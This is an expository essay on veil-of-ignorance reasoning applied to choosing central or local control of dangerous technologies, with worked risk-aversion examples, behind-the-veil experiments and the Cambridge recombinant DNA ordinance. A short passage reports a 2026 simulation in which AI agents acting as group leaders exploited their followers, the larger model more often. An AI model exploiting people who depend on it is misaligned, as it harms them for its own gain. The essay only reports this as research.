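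They also disagreed about probabilities. Rawls accepted them only where people have some evidence for them, while Harsanyi argued that nobody can avoid using them. Suppose someone can choose to receive $100 either if a candidate wins an election or if the candidate loses. Choosing the first bet implies a belief that the candidate has at least an even chance of winning, and choosing the second implies a belief that the chance is at most even. Harsanyi thought that following maximin also implies a probability, and a strange one, because it means acting as if the worst result were nearly certain.

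Rawls thought that rules chosen by maximin would be easier to justify to one's descendants. Harsanyi thought they would be harder to justify, because everyone except the worst-off person could complain that the ancestor who chose them had given that person too much weight.

The philosopher Steven Daskal traces the dispute to an assumption called continuity: if one result is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the second. In the New York example, continuity implies that some chance of a crash is small enough to make the flight worth taking. Daskal argues that a follower of Rawls would most naturally reject continuity, but that rejecting it would still not justify the difference principle. For example, a person may refuse any chance of losing basic freedoms without giving absolute priority to small gains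 for the poorest.

### People who know who they are but not what is coming

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) describe citizens who know who they are but are choosing rules that will govern many later decisions. They cannot tell which side they will be on in each. The owner of a uranium mine knows what she thinks of a ban on reactors, but she is much less sure how she would fare under a rule for deciding about every new technology of the next fifty years. Because she can't design such a rule to favour herself, she has reason to agree to one that works well for people in general.

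Buchanan and Tullock apply this to the share of people who must agree before a group can act. As that share rises, each person expects fewer decisions that harm her, so her expected "external costs" fall. But decision costs rise because reaching agreement takes time, and they rise steeply near unanimity, where anyone can hold out for a better deal. The best share minimises the sum of these two costs.

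Suppose a person expects external costs of 100 × (1 − *k*) and decision costs of 80 × *k*⁴, where *k* is the share of people who must agree. The total is 55 if half must agree and 80 if everyone must. It is lowest, at about 49, when the share is about 68%. If collective decisions could do her twice as much harm, the best share would be about 85%. Buchanan and Tullock likewise expect people to want near-unanimity where a decision could destroy their property or rights.

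This also affects which decisions people would hand to a common authority. If the person in the example would lose 52 by leaving a matter to others' separate decisions, she would support a collective decision only if the share of people who had to agree were between about 56% and 79%. Below that range she would fear the authority too much, and above it agreement would take too much effort. Buchanan and Tullock compare private with collective decisions, but a resident comparing regional with national control would reason the same way.

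They admit that their account fails where people can foresee permanent coalitions and one is already dominant, as with the founders in Aghion and colleagues' model, who expect to rule. Polarised stakes are therefore easier to handle before people know who will win and lose. Residents of a region that might one day host a new industry could agree to strict central licensing, but once the industry employs half of them, they know whether they would gain or lose from such rules.

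Harsanyi and Rawls avoid this difficulty because their veil is a thought experiment that anyone can do at any time, but nobody has to abide by the result. Buchanan and Tullock explain why people might actually agree to a rule, though their explanation holds only while people are uncertain enough about their own futures.

### A choice between local and central control

In an invented example, everyone starts at 100, which stands for income, health and whatever else matters to them. Half the population would gain 40 from a new technology and the other half would lose 40.

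Under local control, the gainers live in regions that adopt the technology, and the losers live in regions that do not. Spillovers from the adopting regions still make the losers worse off by 10, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves everyone at 10. Under central control, the authority is equally likely to permit the technology everywhere or to ban it everywhere. The chance of catastrophe is 2% in either case, since some people might use the technology illegally.

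| System | What happens | Chance | Gainers end at | Losers end at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Gainers' regions adopt it | 90% | 140 | 90 |
| Local | Catastrophe | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Central | Permitted everywhere | 49% | 140 | 60 |
| Central | Banned everywhere | 49% | 100 | 100 |
| Central | Catastrophe | 2% | 10 | 10 |

Someone behind Harsanyi's veil has an equal chance of being a gainer or a loser. If she is risk-neutral, she compares the averages, which are 104.5 for local control and 98.2 for central control. If she is mildly risk-averse, she might have logarithmic utility. To find her certainty equivalent for local control, she averages the logarithms of the results and converts back:

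0.45 × ln 140 + 0.45 × ln 90 + 0.10 × ln 10 = 4.479, and e^4.479 = 88

A strongly risk-averse chooser might have a constant relative risk aversion of 3. "Constant relative" means that her attitude to gambling a given percentage of what she has is the same however much she has. Her utility from a result *x* is −1/(2*x*²), and her certainty equivalent is 1/√(average of 1/*x*²). The mildly risk-averse chooser's logarithmic utility is the case where relative risk aversion is 1. If a coin toss would either double or halve 100, the mildly risk-averse chooser values it at exactly 100 and the strongly risk-averse one at about 69.

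The next table also raises the stakes from 40 to 70, so gainers end at 170 if they can use the technology and losers end at 30 if it comes to them. Everything else stays the same.

| | Local, stakes of 40 | Central, stakes of 40 | Local, stakes of 70 | Central, stakes of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average result | 104.5 | 98.2 | 118 | 98.2 |
| Certainty equivalent, logarithmic utility | 88 | 92 | 96 | 81 |
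| Certainty equivalent, risk aversion of 3 | 30 | 55 | 31 | 43 |
| Worst result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With stakes of 40, local control has the higher average, but both risk-averse choosers prefer central control. With stakes of 70, only the mildly risk-averse chooser switches to local control.

Maximin does not favor either option, because the worst result is 10 under both local and central control. Rawls has a version of the difference principle that breaks ties between the worst positions by comparing the next-worst ones. A chooser who applied the same idea to possible results would compare 90 under local control with 60 or 30 under central control. She would choose local control, even though it is five times as likely to end in catastrophe.

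Rawls's principle concerns positions in society more than accidents, so someone applying it could instead compare the losers' average outcomes. With stakes of 40, losers average 82 under local control and 78.6 under central control, which again favours local control. But losers with logarithmic utility would value local control at 72 and central control at 74, so they would prefer central control. Someone who puts the worst position first may therefore still have to decide how much risk the people in it should bear.

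Another rule is to guarantee everyone a minimum before looking at averages. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, Sarin, whose decision model includes a veil, found that principles guaranteeing a social minimum were the fairest. No system in the example can guarantee a minimum above 10, but a chooser could pick the one that makes her less likely to fall below 50. With stakes of 40, the chance is 10% under local control and 2% under central control. With stakes of 70, losers also fall below 50 whenever the central authority permits the technology, so the chance under central control rises to 26.5% and local control does better. A minimum of 20 would favour central control at both stakes.

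### What drives the reversals

Risk aversion favours central control here only because catastrophe is more likely under local control. If the chance of catastrophe were 2% under both systems, all three choosers would prefer local control at either stake. The table gives the chance under local control at which each chooser would be indifferent between the two systems, keeping the chance under central control at 2%.

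| | Stakes of 40 | Stakes of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 16% | 26.5% |
| Logarithmic utility | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| Risk aversion of 3 | 2.4% | 4.5% |

When polarisation raises the stakes, every chooser will accept a greater chance of catastrophe under local control. The 10% chance in the example is above the mildly risk-averse chooser's limit when the stakes are 40 but below it when they are 70, so she switches from central to local control. It is above the strongly risk-averse chooser's limit in both cases, so she prefers central control both times. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, a chooser prefers central control if her relative risk aversion is above about 0.8 with stakes of 40, or above about 1.8 with stakes of 70.

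Polarisation has this effect because local control lets losers refuse the technology. They end at 90 whether using it would have cost them 40 or 70, while gainers keep their whole gain. A central permit exposes losers to the full loss. The chooser would not switch to local control if refusing protected losers too little. With stakes of 70, for example, the mildly risk-averse chooser would go back to central control if the spillover rose from 10 to more than about 39.

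The result also depends on the central authority being no better than a coin toss. An authority that always banned the technology, with the same 2% chance of catastrophe, would be worth 95.5 to the mildly risk-averse chooser whether the stakes were 40 or 70. Local control is worth 88 to her at stakes of 40 and 96 at stakes of 70, so the two would be almost equal at the higher stakes.

The results depend heavily on how bad the catastrophe is. If it left everyone at 1, the mildly risk-averse chooser would prefer central control even with stakes of 70, by 77 to 76. If it left everyone at 40, the strongly risk-averse chooser would be almost indifferent with stakes of 40, and with stakes of 70 she would prefer local control by 87 to 54. If it left everyone with nothing, neither formula could rank the two systems, because the utility of zero is infinitely low and both systems carry some chance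 of it. A formula with this property violates continuity and leads to the same deadlock as maximin.

In the original example, gainers and losers who know their side, and have the same attitude to risk, would rank the two systems exactly as the chooser behind the veil does. The veil does matter when one side knows that the central authority will decide in its favour. Suppose everyone has logarithmic utility, the stakes are 40 and the central authority is known to ban the technology. Gainers then prefer local control by 108 to 95.5, losers prefer central control by 95.5 to 72, and someone who does not know her side prefers central control by 95.5 to 88. Central control would also result if the losers outvoted the gainers, but the gainers could then complain that nobody had considered their interests.

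### Who counts as a possible person?

Rawls starts from the members of one society, but a dangerous technology may also harm people outside it, and leaving them out can change the answer. Suppose the stakes are 70 and there are as many foreigners as citizens. The foreigners start at 100, gain nothing from the technology and suffer no spillover, but a catastrophe would harm them too. Without them, the mildly risk-averse chooser preferred local control by 96 to 81. If she might also be one of them, she prefers central control by 88 to 87. A veil that covers only one country's citizens therefore tends to favour arrangements that benefit those citizens while exposing foreigners to the danger as well.

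A related difficulty, which Harsanyi and Rawls debated, is how much people should save for future generations. Utilitarianism seemed to demand too much of the present generation. In 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey had calculated that people might have to save more than half of their national income. Harsanyi thought this overstated what later generations would gain. For instance, the canals that several countries built just before the railway age soon lost most of their value.

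The difference principle seemed to demand too little, because it implies that the present generation should save nothing for later ones if they will be richer anyway. Rawls avoided this conclusion by assuming that people behind the veil care about their descendants, which Harsanyi called ad hoc. Without that assumption, the principle would also let the present generation enjoy the benefits of a dangerous technology and leave later, richer generations to bear the harm, unless the harm made them worse off than people today.

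A catastrophe could also prevent future people from existing. Giving the chooser an equal chance of being anyone assumes a fixed list of people, but her choice of institution would affect who is on the list. If she averages only over people who will live, she ignores the loss of those who will never exist. If she includes them, she has to judge how good or bad it is never to exist, and neither Harsanyi's rule nor Rawls's provides a way to do that.

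### Whose probabilities?

The example contains two kinds of probability. The first is the chance of being a gainer or a loser. Harsanyi could defend equal chances of occupying each position without evidence, because he suggested that they can simply express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. The second is the chance of catastrophe, which cannot be derived from a moral principle. Rawls's demand for evidence has more force for this second probability, especially when a technology has never caused a catastrophe and may cause only one.

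When experts disagree about the chance of catastrophe, the limits in the table are more useful than a single answer. If their estimates for local control range from 1% to 8%, the mildly risk-averse chooser prefers local control whichever expert is right. If the estimates range from 5% to 20%, she cannot choose without taking a view on who is right. Harsanyi's point about bets applies to her too. If she chooses central control with stakes of 40, she acts as if the chance of catastrophe under local control were above 8.4%, even if she won't name a figure. These limits assume a 2% chance under central control, which people may dispute just as much.

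### Is aversion to risk the same as concern about inequality?

Harsanyi measures utility by the gambles people accept. Rawls objected that such gambles show only how much people like taking risks, which should not decide what is just. Harsanyi replied that people take or refuse gambles because of how much the results matter to them. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 may badly need the $1,000 and hardly miss the $5. On this reading, the strongly risk-averse chooser avoids catastrophe because life at 10 is terrible, which is morally relevant. But a cautious person and a bold one might suffer equally at 10 and still accept different gambles, so the reply does not fully answer Rawls.

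Differences in caution cause a further problem behind a thick veil, where the chooser does not know her own psychology. With stakes of 70, mildly and strongly risk-averse people disagree about which system is better. The simple average of their certainty equivalents is 63 under local control and 62 under central control, but a different way of comparing people's satisfaction could easily reverse such a close result.

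Someone who does not know their own place faces the same gamble whether half the population is certain to end at 140 and the other half at 60, or one coin toss sends everyone to 140 or everyone to 60. A follower of Harsanyi is therefore indifferent between the two cases. Fleurbaey's criteria can treat them differently, because people end up unequal only when the population is split.

The difference matters a great deal in the example. Suppose an official has an inequality aversion of 3 but is neutral about risks that everyone shares. For each possible outcome, she finds the amount that, if everyone received it, she would consider as good as the unequal results. She then averages these amounts over the outcomes. An official with the opposite attitude averages people's results within each outcome and applies a risk aversion of 3 only across the outcomes.

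| Aversion of 3 to | Local, stakes of 40 | Central, stakes of 40 | Local, stakes of 70 | Central, stakes of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality only | 97 | 87 | 102 | 70 |
| Shared risk only | 31 | 58 | 31 | 58 |
| Both, as behind the veil | 30 | 55 | 31 | 43 |

People who dislike inequality have a reason to prefer local control, because a central permit leaves losers at 60 or 30 while gainers thrive. But catastrophe is less likely under central control, which favours it for people who dislike shared risk. Behind the veil of ignorance, one number has to represent both attitudes, and in this example the fear of catastrophe outweighs the dislike of inequality. Someone who feels more strongly about one than the other would do better to state them separately.

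### Models that come close

No published model appears to combine attitudes to risk, polarised stakes and a veil of ignorance to compare central with distributed institutions, for AI or for anything else. Aghion and colleagues combine all three, but only to decide how easily people should be able to block a single leader. In work on AI, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) suggests that people behind a veil would probably agree that AI should be safe, but would choose different principles for a personal assistant than for AI in schools or hospitals. It does not address who should set the rules. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) considers whether one international body should govern AI, but relies on the history of other international institutions rather than a formal model.

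*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) presents the closest recent model of central and distributed authority. People can act alone or join a group whose leader decides for them. A group has a fixed cost *κ* per round, which its members share equally. Each follower also loses *ℓ* per round by giving up control. Joining is worthwhile only if the group has at least *κ*/(*κ* − *ℓ*) members.

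A leader can exploit a follower, taking an amount *d* in each round until people can next change groups. The follower then notices and leaves with probability *α*. Her departure raises everyone else's share of the fixed cost, including the leader's, but in a large group this hardly matters to the leader. The fear of losing a follower therefore deters exploitation only if

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *ακδ*^*L* / [*d*(1 − *δ*^*L*)]

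where *δ* is the chance that the game continues after each round and *L* is the number of rounds for which members are locked in.

Suppose 30 people face a fixed cost of 12, a loss of control worth 8, a possible theft of 1.5, a 50% chance that a victim leaves, a 90% chance of continuing and a lock-in of one round. A group needs at least three members to be worth joining. With more than six, the leader has reason to exploit someone, because 6 × 5 = 30 is within the limit of 36 but 7 × 6 = 42 is not. Putting everyone in a worthwhile group with an honest leader therefore requires five to ten groups. One central authority would be cheaper to run, but the threat of one person leaving would not keep it honest. Audits, legal penalties or a threat by many followers to leave together could allow larger groups.

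Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also ran ten simulations in which 30 AI agents played such a game. Several groups repeatedly formed side by side but did not last. Agents moved to larger groups to save money, leaders exploited them, and some agents left to join or found other groups. The researchers then compared two language models, GPT-6 Luna and the larger GPT-6 Sol, in identical situations. Both were about equally willing to lead, but Sol started exploiting followers more often.

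Everyone in this model compares average payoffs and knows the fixed cost and the loss of control in advance, so neither risk aversion nor a veil of ignorance plays a role. Unlike in the worked example, people can leave a bad authority, which is a reason to have several. But like mobility between regions, this option gives little protection against a catastrophe that reaches everyone.

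## What do people choose in experiments behind a veil?

Harsanyi expected people behind a veil of ignorance to choose the highest average, and Rawls expected them to protect the worst position. Experimenters can test these predictions by asking people to choose a rule, then assigning them positions by lot and paying them what the rule gives each position.

### A guaranteed minimum

*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes experiments in which groups of five students chose a rule for distributing income. The students came from universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. They studied a sample problem with four possible distributions of yearly household income.

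| Distribution | Lowest class | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest class | Average, if all classes are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $13,000 | $24,000 | $27,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $13,000 | $17,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $16,000 | $21,000 | $24,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $16,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 |

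Harsanyi's rule selects distribution 1 and Rawls's selects distribution 4. The students could also choose to maximise the average income subject to a guaranteed minimum, which selects distribution 3 if the minimum is $14,000. A fourth rule limited the gap between the highest and lowest incomes, and groups could propose others.

In the basic version, each student passed a test on the rules and then made four choices alone. After each choice, she drew a slip from a bag to learn her income class and received $1 for every $10,000 of income. The group then spent about 25 minutes on average discussing which rule to adopt, and voted by secret ballot. If the vote was unanimous, the experimenters drew a distribution that fitted the rule and assigned the students to classes at random. Otherwise, they drew one from all the distributions.

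Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, 63 chose the guaranteed minimum, ten the highest average, seven the limit on the gap and one Rawls's rule. Among groups that had to be unanimous, only seven failed to agree, all of them in Warsaw, where Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa ran a replication and called a vote after five minutes. Nine of the 12 Warsaw groups that agreed chose the guaranteed minimum, as did all 14 North American groups under the same basic conditions.

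Someone who cared only about her own income could also favour a guaranteed minimum. If the five classes are equally likely, anyone with a relative risk aversion between about 0.6 and 6 does best with distribution 3. Frohlich and Oppenheimer cite a model by Howe and Roemer that predicts moderately risk-averse people will choose a guaranteed minimum.

But risk aversion explained little of the variation in how high groups set the minimum. A group's support for redistribution explained 44% of that variation, and support and location together explained 57%. In the discussions, students worried about people starving and about weakening the incentive to work. One student wanted to be rich, but without feeling that other people were hungry.

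The minimum ranged from $2,000 to $24,000. It averaged between about $10,000 and $11,000 at the three North American universities and almost $20,000 in Warsaw. Two groups that agreed on the principle could still choose different institutions if they set different minimums, because in the worked example with stakes of 70, a low minimum favoured central control and a higher one favoured local control.

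### Fairness or risk aversion?

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues asked 2,508 people in Britain to choose a rule for an AI assistant. Each participant joined an online game with three other players, who were really bots. The players harvested trees in four fields, some much denser than others, and the assistant could help them. Participants expected a bonus that rose with their own harvest, up to £1.50.

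Under one rule, the assistant would collect as many trees as possible by helping the players in the dense fields, and under the other it would help the worst-off players. Some participants chose a rule before learning which field they had, while a control group already knew. Weidinger and colleagues ran five versions of the experiment. Their main measure was an odds ratio, which compares the odds that participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off with the odds in the control group.

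| Study | Participants | Version | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic game | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of the basic game | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with a moving character | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Rules labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant difference |

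*How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) gives approximate shares for one of the charts. Almost 75% of participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, compared with almost 25% of those who knew their position. The chart's description also puts the second bar at about half the height of the first, so the 25% may be too low. However, 75% against 25% gives an odds ratio of 9, which fits study 1. The odds ratios in the two largest studies imply a smaller difference, such as 60% against 40%.

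Gabriel and McKee also write that the preference appeared in all five studies, but the difference in study 5 could easily be due to chance. Participants in that study saw charts of each rule's effects but no description in words. The veil may therefore work partly by prompting people to think about a principle, which is harder when the principle isn't stated.

After the game, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which rule she would choose for another round. Some participants had benefited from their first choice but would now do better under the other rule. Among these participants in study 2, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% in the control group. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest, the rates were similar, at 29% behind the veil and 33% in the control group.

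In study 1, risk attitudes explained 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, political orientation explained 2.5% or less, and whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice explained 51.2%. The other studies showed a similar pattern. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil makes people think about fairness and does not influence choices only through fear of ending up in a bad position.

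The formal models attribute caution behind a veil to risk aversion. In Aghion and colleagues' model, though, the best level of insulation is the same whether the penalty *u* represents a person's fear of being ruined or her concern for whoever is ruined.

People's motives can change whether they prefer central or local control. In the worked example, someone averse only to inequality preferred local control, while someone averse only to shared risk preferred central control. If people behind a veil think mainly about fairness between winners and losers, a model based on their risk aversion could predict the wrong choice.

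The gap between 51.2% and 6.5% may be misleading because participants explained their choice after making it, and someone who has just chosen to help "the most disadvantaged" will naturally call that fair. A general questionnaire about risk is a less direct measure. In study 4, participants behind the veil were still more likely to help the worst-off even though nobody else stood to gain or lose, so some of them may simply have wanted to protect their own bonus.

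The stakes were also too small for risk aversion to matter much. Someone with £10,000 and a relative risk aversion of 3 would give up less than a hundredth of a penny to avoid a coin toss between nothing and £1.50. She would give up far more to avoid a coin toss over half her wealth. So even if fairness outweighs risk aversion in a harvesting game, it may not in a decision about a reactor.

An experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch, which Weidinger and colleagues describe, separates risk aversion from concern for others more directly. People behind a veil gave the worst position more priority when their decision affected others than when it affected only themselves. They faced risk themselves in both cases, so the difference suggests that they also care about what happens to others.

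### Choosing how representatives vote

*Choosing Voting Systems behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Weber, 2014) reports an experiment with 223 people, mostly students in Amsterdam. Participants chose between voting systems for an assembly to which several groups of different sizes each sent a representative, as countries do in the Council of the European Union. They chose either before or after learning which group they would belong to.

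In one problem, the groups had 19, 15, 3 and 3 members. Under one system, a proposal passed if the two largest groups supported it, whatever the small groups wanted. Under another, it needed the support of the largest group and any two of the others. Each system came close to a well-known rule for dividing voting power.

The first system approximates a rule that makes each group's Shapley-Shubik power proportional to its size. This power is the share of all possible orderings of the representatives in which adding that group's representative turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The two large groups, with 47.5% and 37.5% of the population, each have half of the power, and the two small groups, with 7.5% each, have none.

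The second system approximates Penrose's Square Root Rule, which makes a group's Banzhaf power proportional to the square root of its size. A group's Banzhaf power depends on how many winning coalitions would lose without its representative. The four groups have 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% of the power in this system, compared with about 37%, 33%, 15% and 15% under an exact square root rule. Participants also saw a third system that followed neither rule. They were shown only diagrams of the winning coalitions, with no explanation of the theories.

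A computer assigned each participant a preference for or against the proposal. Everyone received €12, and at the end one decision by one participant determined the voting system and everyone's group. Group members then received another €12.50 if the assembly's vote matched their assigned preference. In half of the sessions, the computer drew each person's preference separately, so someone behind the veil had almost the same chance of receiving the €12.50 under every system. In the other half, members of a group had the same preference. In the example, the chance was then 71.3% under the first system and 68.4% under the second.

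Behind the veil, participants chose systems with proportional Shapley-Shubik power over square root systems about 63% of the time when preferences were separate, and about 62% of the time when group members agreed. Participants who knew their group mostly chose the system that favoured it. In another problem with shared preferences, members of the smallest group had a 53.2% chance of payment under the proportional system, 59.4% under the square root system and 65.7% under the third system. They tended to rank the systems from the highest chance of payment to the lowest.

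Risk aversion could not influence these choices. The only possible results were €12.50 or nothing, so everyone should have wanted the highest chance of payment. But when all the systems offered practically the same chance, participants behind the veil preferred proportional ones. Weber suggests that these systems match people's intuitions about what makes a good voting system.

In the formal models, an institution's value depends only on its results, so the models exclude any preference for having a say through one's own region. If people do have that preference, they might choose local control even where a central authority would give them slightly better results. Weber's experiment does not test this, because every option was a central assembly making one decision for all groups.

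The preferences Weber found were also modest. Participants had little reason to think hard about each choice, because in a session of 54 people making 18 choices each, any particular choice had a 1 in 972 chance of counting. Of the 223 participants, 81 said afterwards that they had chosen more or less randomly.

### What carries over to dangerous technologies?

The experiments show that hiding people's positions can make their choices less selfish. This finding seems the most likely to carry over to decisions about high-stakes technology, and there is some evidence that it holds when lives are at stake. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked people how they would allocate scarce ventilators. Giving priority to younger patients is expected to save more years of life, but people's own age gives them an interest in the decision.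 Reasoning behind a veil reduced this age-related bias.

The choices people make once they are impartial are less predictable. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups rejected Rawls's rule almost unanimously, while participants in the harvesting game often favoured the worst-off, perhaps partly because the game didn't offer a rule with a guaranteed minimum. People who wanted one had to choose between two rules they liked less.

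Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) survey this field in *Empirical research on ethical preferences* and report that people express different preferences behind a veil than as a planner deciding for others. They also find that people care a great deal about why incomes differ. People might therefore be more willing to accept a loss if it resulted from their own region's decision than if a national vote imposed it.

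The small sums of money make these experiments a weaker guide to choices about catastrophes than to choices about ordinary policies. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to make the stakes feel larger. In some sessions they widened the gap between high and low payoffs, and in others they credited students with $40 and had the groups decide how to distribute losses from it. Neither change significantly affected the minimum that groups chose. However, each comparison involved only 7 to 13 groups, and losing $40 is much less serious than losing a home or a life.

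In all three experiments, the experimenters assigned positions by lot. Participants in the harvesting game could easily work out that they had a one-in-four chance of getting each field, and Weber told participants how likely they were to be in each group. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students did not know which distributions would be available, but they knew that chance would decide their place. Nobody had to judge the probability of an event that had never happened, or decide which experts to believe when several disagreed.

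Weidinger and Gabriel call their work a proof of concept with a relatively small group of British participants in Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023). They do not think such experiments can replace democratic decisions about AI. None of the three experiments offered participants a choice between central and local control of a dangerous technology.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

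An experiment could turn the worked example's choice between local and central control into a game for groups of 20 people, half of them gainers and half losers. Each point would be worth €0.50, so everyone would start with €50. The probabilities would stay the same, and a single draw for the whole group would decide whether a catastrophe occurred, which would leave each person with €5.

Participants would choose between the two systems in one of three roles:

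- Behind the veil, they would choose for the whole group without knowing whether they were gainers or losers.
- Alone, they would face the same payoffs and probabilities, but nobody else would be affected.
- As outsiders, they would choose for the group and receive a fixed fee.

Half the people in each role would have 40 points at stake, and the other half 70. The experimenters would also measure each person's risk aversion with gambles for similar amounts of money.

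The model predicts that, among people who care only about their own payoff, those with a relative risk aversion between about 0.8 and 1.8 will choose central control when the stakes are 40 and local control when they are 70. Those with lower risk aversion should choose local control at both stakes, and those with higher risk aversion should choose central control at both. Comparing the choices of people behind the veil with those of people choosing alone would show how much concern for others changes the choice. Outsiders who disliked only inequality should choose local control at both stakes.

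About 390 people in each of the six conditions would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for central control from 50% to 60%. That is about 2,300 people in total, slightly fewer than Weidinger and colleagues recruited.

Two variations would bring the game closer to real decisions. In one, participants would see two expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe under local control, such as 5% and 20%, without learning which was right. A mildly risk-averse person would make opposite choices depending on which estimate they believed. In the other, some participants would read about "system A" and "system B" while others read about a national regulator and regional ones. This would show whether the wording affects the choice, as it may have in the harvesting game.

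Finally, the experimenters could tell participants which side they were on and that the central authority would ban the technology, and then ask them to choose again. At stakes of 40, a mildly risk-averse gainer who had chosen central control behind the veil would now do better under local control. The share of such people who kept their first choice would indicate whether people would keep an agreement made behind a veil after learning that it left them worse off.

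## Can authority be divided between levels?

Most of the models so far give a decision either to one central authority or to many local ones. Governments often share it between levels instead, in one of five main ways:

- With a central minimum, the central authority sets the laxest rule it will accept, and localities may be stricter.
- With a central maximum, it sets the strictest rule it will accept, and localities may be laxer.
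- With division by subject, one level decides some questions, such as safety, and the other decides the rest, such as cost.
- With a right to opt out, a central permission applies everywhere except where a locality refuses it.
- With a double veto, nobody may use the technology until both levels have approved it.

### Requiring one approval or two

A central minimum, an opt-out and a double veto work in nearly the same way for a yes-or-no licence, because a region can run a reactor only if both levels allow it. If the region does nothing, a nationally approved reactor can go ahead under a minimum or an opt-out, but not under a double veto. Under a central maximum, approval from either level is enough, because a region cannot ban a reactor that the national authority permits but can permit one that the authority would rather ban.

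Suppose nine regions each have an expert who is right 60% of the time, and the national authority has a separate committee of nine such experts. If everyone errs independently, the arrangements give these results:

| | Dangerous technology: chance that at least one region uses it | Dangerous technology: average share of regions that use it | Safe technology: average share of regions that use it |
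|---|---|---|---|
| Local control | 99.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Central control | 26.7% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| Both levels must approve | 26.4% | 10.7% | 44.0% |
| Either level may approve | 99.3% | 56.0% | 89.3% |

Requiring regional as well as national approval cuts the share of regions that use a dangerous technology by more than half on average, compared with central control. That is valuable for an independent risk but hardly helps with a weakest-link risk, because once the national committee has wrongly approved the technology, at least one of the nine regions almost certainly will too. Requiring both approvals also means that more than half of the regions go without a safe technology.

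A double veto works better against a weakest-link risk if no region may start until most regions agree. A dangerous technology would then get permission 7.1% of the time, and a safe one 53.8%.

A central maximum on the strictness of local rules guards against wrong bans but not wrong permissions. It makes most sense where a local refusal would hurt outsiders, such as when one region blocks a power line that its neighbours need.

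A central minimum is most useful when rules are a matter of degree. In the earlier example of safety inspections with a spillover of 0.2, a minimum of 2.8 inspections would leave region A free to buy the 4.8 it wants and would raise region B from 1.6 to 2.8. The net benefit would be 3.44, which is close to the ideal of 3.46 and higher than the roughly 3.1 under either local control or a uniform level. But the central authority has to choose the right minimum, and Crémer and Palfrey found that voters tend to choose one that is too strict.

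### A city adds to national guidelines

In June 1976, the year after the Asilomar conference, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research. They graded experiments by how securely a laboratory had to contain them, with P4 the highest level. Harvard University was planning a facility for this research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that the city council voted 5–4 in July for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and set up a review board.

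The council later extended the moratorium by four months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. The board, whose members were mostly lay citizens, heard 75 hours of testimony. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board unanimously found the research safe enough to proceed under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

The Cambridge City Council voted 9–0 in February 1977 to pass the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology*. The ordinance made the NIH guidelines local law, with a fine of $200 a day for violations. For P3 experiments, it also required laboratories to use host organisms that the NIH had certified as meeting a further standard of biological containment. It banned any experiments that the NIH considered more hazardous than these.

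The city also protected itself against a mistaken relaxation of the national guidelines. If the NIH assigned an experiment a lower containment level than it had in June 1976, a city committee had to review and approve the change. By 1993, according to the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), new NIH amendments took effect locally unless the health commissioner acted within 60 days. If the NIH abolished its guidelines, the last version would stay in force in Cambridge.

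The research went ahead after a delay of about seven months. Harvard, frustrated by its dealings with the city, pressed for federal control of the standards. Cambridge kept its rules and extended them in 1981 amid concern about private industry, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. The 1993 code required both firms and universities to renew their permits every year and still banned work at the highest containment level.

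Nobody can tell from this history whether the stricter rules prevented an accident. The rules could reduce only risks that began in Cambridge, since an organism that escaped from a laboratory in neighbouring Boston could still cross the river. Berkeley and San Diego also tried to regulate such research at their universities, according to the National Library of Medicine's note on the City of Cambridge ordinance. Cambridge would still have depended on the NIH and every other city with a laboratory for protection against a danger that could spread.

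### Safety at the centre, other reasons below

In the United States, the federal government controls nuclear power safety, and states have kept control over other matters. California barred new nuclear plants until there was a federally approved way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. The state argued that a plant with nowhere to send its waste would be an expensive and unreliable source of power. The utility Pacific Gas and Electric argued that the ban was really a safety rule, and that federal law therefore pre-empted (displaced) it.

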